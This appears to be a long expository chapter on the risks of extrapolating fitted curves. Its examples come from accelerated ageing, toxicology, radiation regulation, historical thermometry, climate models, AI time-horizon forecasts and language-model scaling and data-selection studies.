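
A least-squares line always passes through (x̄, ȳ), where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the data, so it can have the wrong height at x̄ or the wrong slope. If s is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of measurements, the typical error in height is s/√n. The typical error in slope is s/√Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the x values from x̄, so more widely spread x values give a more precise slope.

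At a target x₀, the slope error is multiplied by the distance x₀ − x̄. A new measurement there would also have its own noise, s. These errors are independent, so their squares add, and the standard error of the prediction is

s √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

Without the 1 under the root, the formula gives the error of the fitted line itself.

Suppose a developer trains four models with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations and fits a line to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of compute. The average exponent is 19.5 and Sxx is 5. The standard error of the fitted line is 0.84s at 10²¹ operations and 2.07s at 10²⁴, so it grows only about 2.5 times when the developer extrapolates a thousand times beyond the largest model.

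A 95% *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the new measurement 95% of the time. With only four points, the developer has a poor estimate of s, so the interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2. If that estimate is 0.5%, the interval at 10²⁴ is about ±5%.

All of this assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. The invented loss curve with a floor of 1.8, from the discussion of residuals, has the same spacing and extrapolation distance. A straight line fitted to it has an s of 2% and gives a forecast of 1.63, with an interval from 1.34 to 1.99. The true loss is 2.05, which is outside the interval. Three runs at each size, differing by 0.5%, would narrow the interval to between 1.55 and 1.73 without making the forecast more accurate.

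### Accelerated ageing

Sometimes the shape of the curve is known from physics, but one of its constants is uncertain. For example, a manufacturer can't wait ten years to find out whether an electronic part will last that long, so it heats the part and measures how long it takes to fail.

The *Arrhenius law* says that the rate of a chemical reaction is proportional to exp(−E/kT). T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and E is the *activation energy*, the barrier that molecules have to get over in order to react. If such a reaction wears the part out, then

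life in use / life in the oven = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_oven)].

From an oven at 125 °C (398 K) to use at 55 °C (328 K), the exponent is 6.22 × E, where E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV). If E is 0.7 eV, a part lasts about 78 times longer in use than in the oven, so one that survives 1,000 hours in the oven would last nearly nine years. If E is 0.5 eV, it lasts about 22 times longer, which is about two and a half years.

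The manufacturer can estimate the activation energy, E, by adding a second oven at 145 °C. The logarithm of life is a straight line when plotted against 1/T, so this is the same problem as before. The distance in 1/T from 125 °C to 55 °C is about 4.5 times the distance between the two ovens, so a 10% error in the ratio of the two lives becomes a 53% error in the prediction. Testing at 85 °C instead of 125 °C, closer to the target, would shrink the disagreement between the predictions for 0.7 and 0.5 eV from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold, but the test would take ten times as long if E is 0.7 eV.

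These calculations fail if different processes dominate at high and low temperatures. Suppose a process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV causes 90% of failures at 125 °C, and another with 0.3 eV causes the remaining 10%. Cooling to 55 °C slows the first process 78-fold but the second only 6.5-fold, so the second then causes 57% of failures. If failure rates are constant over time, parts last 37 times as long as at 125 °C, rather than the 78 times predicted from the first process alone.

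The second oven would hardly reveal this. At 145 °C the slower process causes only 6% of failures, so a line through the two temperatures gives an activation energy of 0.67 eV and a predicted factor of 64. Opening the failed parts to see what broke would be more useful. If the failures came from a plastic seal that softens at 110 °C, the oven test is almost no help in predicting how long the parts will last at 55 °C.

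### Curves that separate below the data

Toxicologists usually don't know the shape of their dose-response curve. They give animals doses high enough to produce tumours in a group of affordable size, then extend a curve from those results to the much lower doses that people get.

In a hypothetical experiment, 10% of animals develop tumours at a dose of 100 and 50% at a dose of 400, while unexposed animals develop none. Three standard curves pass exactly through both points.

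| Curve | Tumours at dose 200 | Tumours at dose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull, 1 − exp(−k × dose^m) | 24% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Log-logistic | 25% | 1 in 13,000 |
| Log-probit | 26% | 1 in 66 million |

The log-logistic curve has the same form as the curve METR fits to task lengths, but it rises instead of falling. The log-probit curve assumes that each animal has its own tolerance and that the logarithms of the tolerances follow a bell curve. Telling the Weibull curve from the log-probit curve at dose 200 would take about 2,500 animals, yet their predictions at dose 1 differ by a factor of 13,000. A straight line from the point at dose 100 down to zero predicts a risk of 1 in 1,000 at dose 1, which is higher than any of the curves predict.

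A prediction from real data can be very uncertain even if the chosen curve is right. The National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation* gives an example of rats fed hexachlorophene, a disinfectant. Brain lesions appeared in only two of six groups of 20 rats, affecting 10 rats in one group and 3 in the other. A log-logistic curve fitted to these data gave an estimated risk of about 3 in 100,000 at a low dose, with a 95% interval from 3 in 100 million to almost 1 in 10. This interval includes only the uncertainty in that curve's parameters.

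A second example compares curves for the dioxin TCDD, which shrinks the thymus, an organ of the immune system. Log-probit and log-logistic curves gave reductions at a low dose that differed about 5-fold for female rats, 50-fold for male rats and several hundredfold for male mice. The National Academies likewise describe formulas for the insecticide chlordane that fit the experimental range but give widely different estimates at low doses. They conclude that narrowing the uncertainty requires a better understanding of how low doses affect cell growth, so Norton's licensing facts are missing in this case.

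### An experiment with 24,000 mice

An obvious remedy is to test lower doses on more animals. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012) reviews three very large experiments that tried this.

The best known is the ED01 study, run by the National Center for Toxicological Research in the United States and named for the effective dose that produces tumours in an extra 1% of animals. Ordinary studies could detect only increases of about 4 to 6% or more. The researchers divided 24,192 female mice into 81 treatment groups and fed them either no carcinogen or 2-acetylaminofluorene at one of seven doses from 30 to 150 parts per million (ppm).

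They reported a nearly linear response over the range of doses and dismissed the idea of a threshold, a dose below which the chemical does nothing. A task force from the Society of Toxicology disagreed, arguing that they had not accounted for when the tumours appeared, and that when timing was considered, the chemical had no effect on bladder tumours below 60 ppm.

Purchase and Auton replotted the results and found that the apparent threshold depended partly on the axes. A threshold seemed obvious with dose on a logarithmic scale and tumours on an ordinary one, but was less evident when both scales were logarithmic. This is because even a response exactly proportional to dose looks flat and then rises steeply when only the dose axis is logarithmic. Waddell used such a plot to claim thresholds for both liver and bladder tumours. His critics replied that the plot could not show the unexposed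 mice, since zero has no logarithm, and that it compressed the data at low doses.

Purchase and Auton also calculated that confirming a change in bladder tumours as small as the one seen at 30 ppm would take a group of 27,000 mice, more than the whole experiment used. The risks that regulators worry about are too small for even an experiment of this size to detect. If all 24,192 mice had received one dose and none had developed a tumour, the true risk could still have been about 1 in 8,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency's target for a "virtually safe dose" is one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime.

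Fish are cheaper to keep, so Bailey and colleagues fed 40,800 rainbow trout various doses of dibenzo[a,l]pyrene, a potent carcinogen. Bogen (2014), in *Mechanistic Models Fit to ED001 Data*, says the results have the best low-dose resolution of any experiment that induced tumours. Bailey's group tried nine curves, and three fitted well. Two of these gave 66 and 186 parts per billion as the dose expected to cause one extra liver cancer per million fish. The standard straight line, drawn from higher doses, gave 0.126 parts per billion, a more cautious estimate by a factor of about 500 to 1,500.

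The best-fitting curve had a slope of 2.28 on logarithmic axes, so a tenfold lower dose cuts the risk about 190-fold. The researchers also measured damage to the fish's DNA, hoping to use it as a proxy for cancer at doses too low to produce measurable tumours. DNA damage rose less steeply with dose, with a slope of 1.31. Using it to extend the curve put the dose for a one-in-a-million risk at 2.5 parts per billion, far below the estimates based on tumours. The proxy therefore introduced a gap between the outcome measured, DNA damage, and the outcome being predicted, cancer.

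Results differ in other animals. In an experiment on 4,080 rats, Peto and colleagues found that below 1 ppm of nitrosamines, liver tumours rose roughly in proportion to the dose, but tumours of the oesophagus did not. A straight line from high doses to zero can also understate the risk. In *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981) gave some mice a single dose of a carcinogen, followed by a second substance that promotes tumours. Cutting the first dose 30-fold reduced the effect only 3-fold, so a straight line would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more.

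### The linear no-threshold rule

Regulators have to choose a curve even when the data can't determine its shape. For radiation, most have used the *linear no-threshold* (LNT) model, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero.

One argument for extrapolating linearly to low doses is that radiation may add to processes that already cause cancer. Suppose the risk is k(b + d)², where k is a constant, b is the damage people have anyway and d is the damage from the extra dose. The extra risk is then k(2bd + d²). When d is much smaller than b, the d² term is negligible, so halving the dose roughly halves the extra risk, even though total risk depends on the square of the damage. If b were zero, halving the dose would cut the risk to a quarter. Peto's rats fit this pattern, because liver tumours were common in untreated animals and oesophageal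 tumours were absent. The argument works only if the damage from radiation adds to the damage already there.

The long-running study of atomic bomb survivors also provides evidence from humans. According to the International Commission on Radiological Protection's summary, quoted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, the survivors' risk of solid cancers is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray. At lower doses, ordinary variation in cancer rates and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

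Small increases in cancer risk are hard to detect because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. Suppose a dose of 100 millisieverts (mSv) raises this to 20.5%. (For X-rays and gamma rays, a milligray is equivalent to a millisievert.) A study would need about 100,000 exposed people and as many unexposed ones for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If 10 mSv raises the risk to 20.05%, it would need about 10 million of each. Even then, a slight difference in how much the two groups smoked could outweigh the effect of the radiation.

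The case against LNT is that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, so radiation may do less harm per unit of dose when the dose is small or spread out over time. Radiation scientists often allow for this by reducing the slope at low doses, but how much to reduce it is a judgement. Some critics claim that low doses are beneficial. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected three petitions to abandon LNT, finding no compelling evidence for basing radiation protection on a benefit from low doses.

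A separate objection is to the rules regulators base on the model. If every dose carries some risk, operators seem to have a reason to keep reducing doses, and US rules required them to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Critics say this led companies to spend heavily on tiny reductions. This objection is about costs, so it could be right even if LNT is exactly true.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to reconsider both. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he claimed in the order that the models "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". In January 2026 the Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own radiation rules, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The Commission published its proposal on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

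The Commission proposes to drop the ALARA requirement but keep the linear model. It found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" and no scientific agreement on a threshold for cancer. It also cites a 2020 analysis concluding that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv, below the 50 mSv a year that US rules allow workers. In place of ALARA, operators would have to take particular precautions when doses reach set levels below the legal limits.

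Current dose limits would stay, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*, although operators could apply for higher limits on doses to the public in particular cases. Public comment closed on 31 August 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the Commission confirmed the science behind LNT while weakening the protections based on it.

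The Commission is right to treat the curve and the precautions as separate questions. The straight line is a reasonable default for a regulator who has to choose, but its use in law is not evidence that it is accurate at 1 mSv.

### How fast AI time horizons grow

Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem, except that they extrapolate over dates instead of doses. METR's table of January 2026 gives three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. The doubling times differ only in the year the fit starts. The table applies each one to the 320-minute horizon METR gave at the time for Claude Opus 4.5.

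| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from less than two working weeks to most of a working year. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or growth of about 5 to 11 times a year. The doubling times for the trends that begin in 2019 and 2024 both fall outside that range. The interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from the choice of starting year.

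Choosing a starting year means deciding which models belong to the current regime. If developers changed how they trained models around 2024 in a way that permanently sped up progress, the older models belong to another regime, and including them makes the forecast underestimate future progress. If the speed-up was temporary, leaving them out makes the forecast overestimate it. A shorter window also makes Sxx smaller, so noise affects the slope more. A forecaster who prefers the 2024 trend should be able to say what changed in 2024, because almost any recent acceleration looks like a new regime when the forecaster picks the window after seeing a bend in the graph.

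The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved from its old suite of tasks to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5's was 55% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It attributes little of the change to its new testing software.

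All three rows of the table assume that the doubling time stays constant. A 2026 reanalysis of METR's task results dropped that assumption and fitted four trajectories for AI ability. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons. Two others could curve upwards, and the fourth levelled off. All four predicted the existing results about equally well. The fourth almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three all eventually reached it, at different dates.

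A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis had left out models from before 2023, and that some of the curves would probably fit those models badly. The analyst added them, and the scores were still close. However, the older models produced a visible bend that no single smooth curve matched well, which again raises the question of whether the data span more than one regime.

Past measurements are little help in working out whether the doubling time is changing. In an invented example, the horizon is 320 minutes today and the next doubling will take 120 days. If every doubling takes 120 days, the horizon was 39 minutes a year ago and will be 360 hours in two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, those figures become 56 minutes and about 2,500 hours. If each takes 10% more, they become 23 minutes and 170 hours. The forecasts for two years ahead differ by a factor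 of 15, but the values for a year ago differ by a factor of only 2.4. That is less than the uncertainty for a single model, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3.

The curve in which doubling times keep getting shorter also reaches an infinite horizon after 1,200 days. That is a reason not to extend it that far, but it could still be accurate over the next year.

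### Reporting a range

A forecaster who has several plausible curves should report what each one predicts. They should fix the list of curves before anyone sees the forecasts, and have a reason for each curve based on the causes at work, like the reason for putting a floor in a language model's loss curve. A good fit is not enough, since all three dose curves in the table above fit perfectly.

Each curve then gets its own forecast and prediction interval. Reporting only the best-fitting curve, or only the average, hides the disagreement between the curves. If the three dose curves get equal weight, the average risk at dose 1 is about 1 in 11,000. That may be the right figure for estimating how many people will fall ill, but it depends almost entirely on the weight given to the two higher curves. Readers who see the separate forecasts and the weights can recalculate the average with different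 weights.

A forecast of AI horizons made in January 2026 could have read: "One year after Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on tasks like METR's will be about 37 hours if the trend since 2023 continues, 19 hours if the trend since 2019 does, and 93 hours if the trend since 2024 does. These figures take Opus 4.5's own horizon as 320 minutes, although it could be anywhere from 170 to 729. They also assume a constant doubling time." Unlike a single number, this forecast shows how much the prediction depends on which trend continues. The range of 19 to 93 hours is not a 95% interval, because the true trend may not be among the three.

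Stating how far ahead the curves agree also helps. The trends since 2019 and since 2024 stay within a factor of three of each other for about eight months. Someone who can tolerate an error of that size can use either trend for a plan that ends within that time, but planning two years ahead requires choosing one or preparing for both.

Toxicologists have a similar way to avoid extending a curve too far. Crump (1984) proposed reporting a *benchmark dose*, a cautious estimate of the dose that raises the tumour rate by a set amount, such as 1% or 10%. Because that dose lies in or near the measured range, it normally depends little on the choice of curve. Regulators can divide it by the dose people get, which gives a *margin of exposure*. As Idahosa-Taylor explains, they treat a margin above 10,000 as a low concern. In the invented experiment, all three curves put the 10% dose at 100, so the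 margin for people who get a dose of 1 is at most 100. The margin can't be used to tell whether the risk to those people is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 66 million.

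## Testing the extrapolation before relying on it

A forecaster with several plausible curves can often rule some out before anyone builds the target. One way is to hide the largest measurements, predict them from the smaller ones and look at the error, which reveals a bend inside the measured range. Another is to measure the same quantity by an independent method wherever both methods work, which can reveal a faulty proxy. The forecaster can also publish a prediction and wait for new data. That takes longest, but only new data can reveal a change beyond the range anyone has measured.

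### Hiding the largest measurement

In the earlier invented example, where the loss curve has a floor of 1.8, the developer has losses at C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a pure power law fits all four to within 1.5%. If the developer hides the last loss and fits the power law to the other three, it predicts 2.39 at C = 1,000. The true loss is 2.51, so the prediction is 4.6% too low. A power law fitted to the first two losses predicts 2.72 for the third, 2.9% below the true value of 2.80. Two misses in the same direction suggest that the true curve is bending away from the fitted one.

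This is a *held-out test*, which compares a prediction with data the forecaster didn't use to make it. The test covers a tenfold increase in C, but the developer wants to forecast across a thousandfold increase, to C = 1,000,000, where the power law's prediction is 20% too low. Testing a thousandfold increase would mean predicting the loss at C = 1,000 from the loss at C = 1 alone, and one point can't determine a slope. Most held-out tests cover a shorter distance than the forecast they support, so the forecaster should report both distances.

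The test also loses its value if the developer sees the error, changes the formula and tries again, because after enough attempts some formula will succeed by luck. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoided this when they predicted benchmark scores for OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Using copies of the model from its first 80,000 training steps, they fitted candidate measures to the first half of the copies, picked the measure that best predicted the second half, and only then forecast the scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on.

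Forecasts from the new measure missed by 2.4 percentage points on average over ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 points for forecasts from the loss on general text and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the sensible ending to a passage, every curve fitted the early copies well, with an R² above 0.9, but the loss-based forecast was still wrong by 9 points. However, the new measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and the test used only one training run.

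A mercury thermometer tested this way down to −30 °C would pass, but it would not work at −45 °C because the mercury would be solid.

### The frozen thermometers

People made that mistake in the eighteenth century and took about fifty years to correct it. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* summarise the story from the book of the same name by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science. Between 1733 and 1743 the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded a false reading of −120 °F (−84 °C) in Siberia because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen and shrunk. The reading seemed believable because he also described birds dropping out of the air as if dead.

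In the winter of 1759–60 Joseph Adam Braun cooled a thermometer in St Petersburg with a mixture of nitric acid and ice. According to the 1797 Encyclopaedia Britannica, part of the mercury had already frozen when the reading reached −69 °F, but he did not suspect it and was pleased to have beaten the record. When he added fresh snow to the mixture, the reading fell to −100, −240 and then −352 °F. He thought the thermometer had broken, took it out and found the mercury solid.

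Even this didn't settle the temperature at which mercury freezes, because people still assumed the readings were correct. In *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783), Blagden recalls that people at first put the freezing point at 500 or 600 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, and that hardly anyone dared to suggest less than 100 below. A second mercury thermometer would not have helped, since it would have frozen too. The chemist Joseph Black saw the difficulty, and says in a letter printed with Hutchins's report that freezing the mercury of the thermometer itself is not a convenient way to find the temperature.

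Thomas Hutchins, who governed a trading post on Hudson Bay, solved the problem in 1781–82 with instructions from Black and Henry Cavendish. He put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled both. The mercury in the cylinder froze first. A liquid stays at nearly the same temperature while it freezes, so the thermometer, whose own mercury was still liquid, showed the freezing point, −40 °F (also −40 °C). Coxe, in *Travels in Russia*, also credits a spirit thermometer, which did not freeze as soon as the mercury and so showed how cold the cooling mixture really was.

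It was still unclear whether liquid mercury contracts evenly as it cools. The physicist Jean-André De Luc had argued in 1772 that mercury does and alcohol doesn't, but a disagreement between two thermometers doesn't alone show which is wrong. In 1837 Claude Pouillet used methods that rely on different physics. He compared the expansion of air with the current from a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces electricity when heated or cooled, and found that they agreed. His thermocouple put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that.

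The modern value is about −39 °C, so all of Pouillet's instruments read more than a degree too low. Their agreement ruled out an error of hundreds of degrees but made the result look more precise than it was.

### Wedgwood's clay

Mercury boils at about 357 °C, far below the temperature of a pottery kiln. In 1782, the potter Josiah Wedgwood therefore proposed a thermometer made of clay. Clay shrinks when fired, and he believed that the final size of a piece depended only on the greatest heat it had reached. An unfired piece fitted the widest part of a tapering brass gauge, where the scale read zero (Royal Society, 2023). After firing, the piece slid further along the gauge, and the potter read the temperature from the scale at that point.

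Wedgwood then wanted to convert his degrees to Fahrenheit. His clay pieces did not shrink at temperatures a mercury thermometer could measure, so he used the expansion of a piece of silver to connect the two scales. He compared the silver with mercury at low temperatures and with clay at high ones, and concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 °F. The table compares some of his conversions, as NYU gives them, with modern values.

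| | Wedgwood's degrees | His conversion, °F | Modern value, °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red heat visible in daylight | 0 | 1,077 | 1,036 |
| Copper melts | 27 | 4,587 | about 1,984 |
| Silver melts | 28 | 4,717 | about 1,763 |
| Gold melts | 32 | 5,237 | about 1,948 |
| Cast iron melts | 130 | 17,977 | 2,100–2,190 |

Josiah Wedgwood's conversion from clay shrinkage to temperature was 4% too high at the bottom of his scale, 2.7 times too high for the melting point of silver, and more than 8 times too high for that of cast iron. By modern values, one of his degrees was worth about 26 °F between red heat and the melting point of silver, but about 4 °F between there and the melting point of cast iron, so no single conversion factor could have worked. A revised factor, less than half as large, put silver at 1,893 °F, 7% too high, and cast iron at 8,696 °F, still four times too high. Wedgwood also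 ranked copper's melting point below those of silver and gold, when it is the highest of the three.

Chang sets two conditions for extending a measurement beyond its old range. *Conformity* means the new method must fit what the concept already means in the new range. For instance, people who had never measured a kiln's temperature still knew that a fiercer fire is hotter. *Overlap* means the old and new methods should give consistent results where both work.

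Wedgwood tried to meet both conditions, but his overlap was poor. He assumed that silver expands in proportion to mercury at the lower end and to the shrinkage of clay at the upper end. Chang compares the result to "a bridge made of three twisted planks". The silver also had to stay solid, so it could check the clay only up to 28 of Wedgwood's degrees, but he used the scale beyond 170.

Wedgwood's critics used other methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum or the amount of ice that a hot object melts. Chang argues that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. They agreed only roughly, with values for the melting point of silver from 1,000 to 2,233 °F, but this still made Wedgwood's 4,717 °F look very unlikely. The platinum method fails if platinum expands unevenly, and the ice method fails if hot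 metal holds a different amount of heat per degree than cold metal. There is little reason to expect two such errors to match. By contrast, the simulations of the Lucy Ashton probably all left out the same things.

The same test can expose mistakes in AI research, such as the fitting error that made one of Hoffmann's three estimates disagree with the other two.

### A new generation of climate models

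Climate models disagree about *climate sensitivity*, which is how much the Earth will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. An *emergent constraint* is a relation across many models between a quantity we can observe today and one we can't observe yet. If the relation is tight, scientists measure the first quantity in the real world and use the relation to estimate the second.

In an invented example, thirty climate models have an average sensitivity of 3 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. Across the models, sensitivity equals 1 + 2X, with a scatter of 0.4 °C, where X is some feature of the present climate. Satellites measure X as 1.1 ± 0.1. The constrained estimate is 1 + 2 × 1.1 = 3.2 °C, with a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.2²), or about 0.45 °C. The observation nearly halves the uncertainty, provided that the real climate lies on the same line as the models.

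Researchers run their climate models on a common set of experiments, in rounds known as CMIP. Many of them found emergent constraints in the fifth round, CMIP5. They had published these relations before the models of the next round, CMIP6, became available, so the new models provided a fair test.

Relations involving snow did well. In spring, snow melts and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Alex Hall and Xin Qu showed in 2006 that models with a strong effect each spring also have a strong effect over a century of warming. Chad Thackeray and colleagues reported in 2021 that this relation was as strong in CMIP6 as before, and that a similar one for sea ice was slightly weaker.

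Relations for climate sensitivity itself did much worse. Manuel Schlund and colleagues tested eleven of them in 2020 and found that nearly all had weakened in CMIP6, many of them greatly, so the relations narrowed the range of sensitivity less than they had seemed to. In the invented example, if the scatter rose to 0.75 °C, the standard error would be 0.78 °C and measuring X would be almost pointless.

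The mechanism probably explains the difference. The spring melt and the long-term melt involve the same snow, ground and sunlight. Most of the eleven relations involved clouds, and each tracked one or a few cloud processes. Sensitivity depends on many processes, and the new models represent some of them differently. Schlund's group concluded that such a relation is better used to constrain the process behind it than the total warming.

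Climate scientists ask for a mechanism before they believe a constraint because chance correlations are easy to find. There are only a few dozen models, and each produces thousands of variables. If someone checks 1,000 variables unrelated to climate sensitivity, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test for a correlation. Many models also share code, so the number of independent models is even smaller. A proposed mechanism, which is the kind of licensing fact Norton asks for, shortens the list of variables worth checking. Researchers can also test it separately by altering the process in one model and seeing whether both quantities change together.

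### Forecasts of large training runs

The best-known forecast of a large AI model's performance is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began. The loss fell almost exactly on the curve, although OpenAI showed this on a chart instead of stating an error. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's success on part of a set of short programming problems. These forecasts were mostly good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. DeepSeek also used a chart to show its forecast for its 67-billion-parameter model, which extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute.

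Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, studied models that gain layers partway through training. They fitted a scaling law to runs of about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and used it to choose the size of a much bigger run, whose model they expected to match the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the CORE collection of benchmarks. That model ended with 7.4 billion parameters and took 1.23 × 10²¹ operations to train, which they give as 8 times the compute of the largest fitted run.

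The model's CORE score was 0.387 against a forecast of 0.384, and its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. Chen and colleagues describe the loss as landing on the predicted curve. That is fair for someone planning a run who wants to know roughly how good the model will be, but an error of 0.03 can be too large for choosing between designs. In one of their smaller experiments, badly chosen training settings raised the loss by 0.0078, which was enough to hide the advantage of a new design as models grew.

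Chen's group also predicts that the advantage of growing models over standard ones will increase with compute. At the size of the big run, 1.23 × 10²¹ operations, a standard model should need 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and at 10²⁵ operations, 2.7 times. The test gives this prediction less support than it seems to, because they didn't train a standard model at the size of the big run. The 1.8 therefore comes from fitted laws, not from comparing two finished models. If the standard model would also have beaten its forecast by 0.03, the gap might be no wider than at smaller sizes. The prediction for 10²⁵ operations also extends to about 8,000 times the compute of the run they tested.

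These forecasts all succeeded, and successes are easier to publish. Suppose half of all such forecasts turn out well, and developers publish four-fifths of the good ones and one-fifth of the bad ones. Then 80% of published forecasts will be good. Nothing suggests that OpenAI, DeepSeek or Chen's group hid a failure, but each published the forecast together with the result, so readers can't count the forecasts that nobody wrote up. A developer could easily fix this by publishing the fitted formula, the planned compute and the tolerated error on the day a run starts. An encrypted copy would also work if the developer committed to releasing the key whatever the result.

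### Predicting which option wins

A developer often only needs to know which of two sets of training text will produce the better model, not the exact loss. An error that affects both forecasts equally doesn't change the choice.

A developer who uses small models to choose a training set normally trains only one large model, on the chosen set. If that model is good, it is little evidence that the method works, since one of the rejected sets might have produced a better model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training models on every candidate set at full size. It used 25 sets of training text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random starting points, for 1,050 models in all.

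DataDecide ranked 25 pretraining datasets by how well models with 150 million parameters did on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then compared this with the ranking at 1 billion. The small models put about 80% of pairs in the right order, using about a fortieth of the compute per model. That is about 240 of the 300 possible pairs, while guessing would get about 150. It doesn't mean that the top-ranked dataset has an 80% chance of being the best of the 25, because it would have to beat all 24 others, including some close rivals. But choosing the wrong one of two close rivals does little harm, since the resulting models perform about equally well.

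Some of the 60 mistakes are unavoidable, because the large models' scores are noisy too. Scores from runs that differ only in their random starting point can have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With that much noise, if one training set is better than another by 1 point, a developer who trained a single full-size model on each would pick the wrong set about 36% of the time.

A ranking at one size also can't show whether two curves will cross. Suppose the loss is 1.8 + 2.0 C^(−0.15) for text A and 1.9 + 1.8 C^(−0.17) for text B. B has the lower loss at every measured size, but A has the lower loss at C = 1,000,000.

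| C | Loss with A | Loss with B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.72 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 (not measured) | 2.05 | 2.07 | −0.02 |

A developer who tests at several sizes can look for warning signs like B's shrinking lead. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a full scaling law to each option, and for the same compute none beat ranking the options at one size, though in principle they should have done better. The fitted trends crossed often, and it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. The likely reason is that extending a curve multiplies the noise in its slope, and this caused more errors than detecting real crossings prevented.

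### How small the models can be

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well small models predict the behaviour of large ones as the gap in size grows. They trained models on ten sets of text and measured each model's loss on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. This was true even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. Models with 40 million parameters used 370 times less compute than the large ones, and their losses still tracked the large models' losses closely on four test sets, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

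A strong correlation across ten very different sets of text doesn't guarantee good choices between similar ones. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to pick individual training examples for the 760-million-parameter model, the picks always beat random ones, but the benefit began to fall once the small model used a quarter of the larger model's compute, rather than 1/175 of it.

Changing the training settings can reverse the ranking of two datasets even when the model size stays the same. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a popular set of web text and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original was better at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates was better at a slightly higher one. Researchers usually train every option with identical settings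 to make the comparison fair, but this can be quite unfair, because the large model will get settings tuned to whichever text wins.

They explain the reversal with a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the change in loss is roughly

−ηa + ½η²b,

where a measures how well the text points the model in the right direction and b how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose text A has a = 3 and b = 10, and text B has a = 2 and b = 2. At η = 0.1 the loss falls by 0.25 with A and 0.19 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.3 it falls by 0.45 with A and 0.51 with B.

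When η is tiny, the second term almost vanishes and only a matters. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This makes the small models worse, but they are needed only to compare sets of training text. The team tested the idea on 23 sets of text, tuning the large models separately for each. They compared the small and large models' rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and rose above 0.92 at the lower rates for all three families of small model. If the results follow bell curves, the share of pairs in the right order rose from less than 78% to about 88%.

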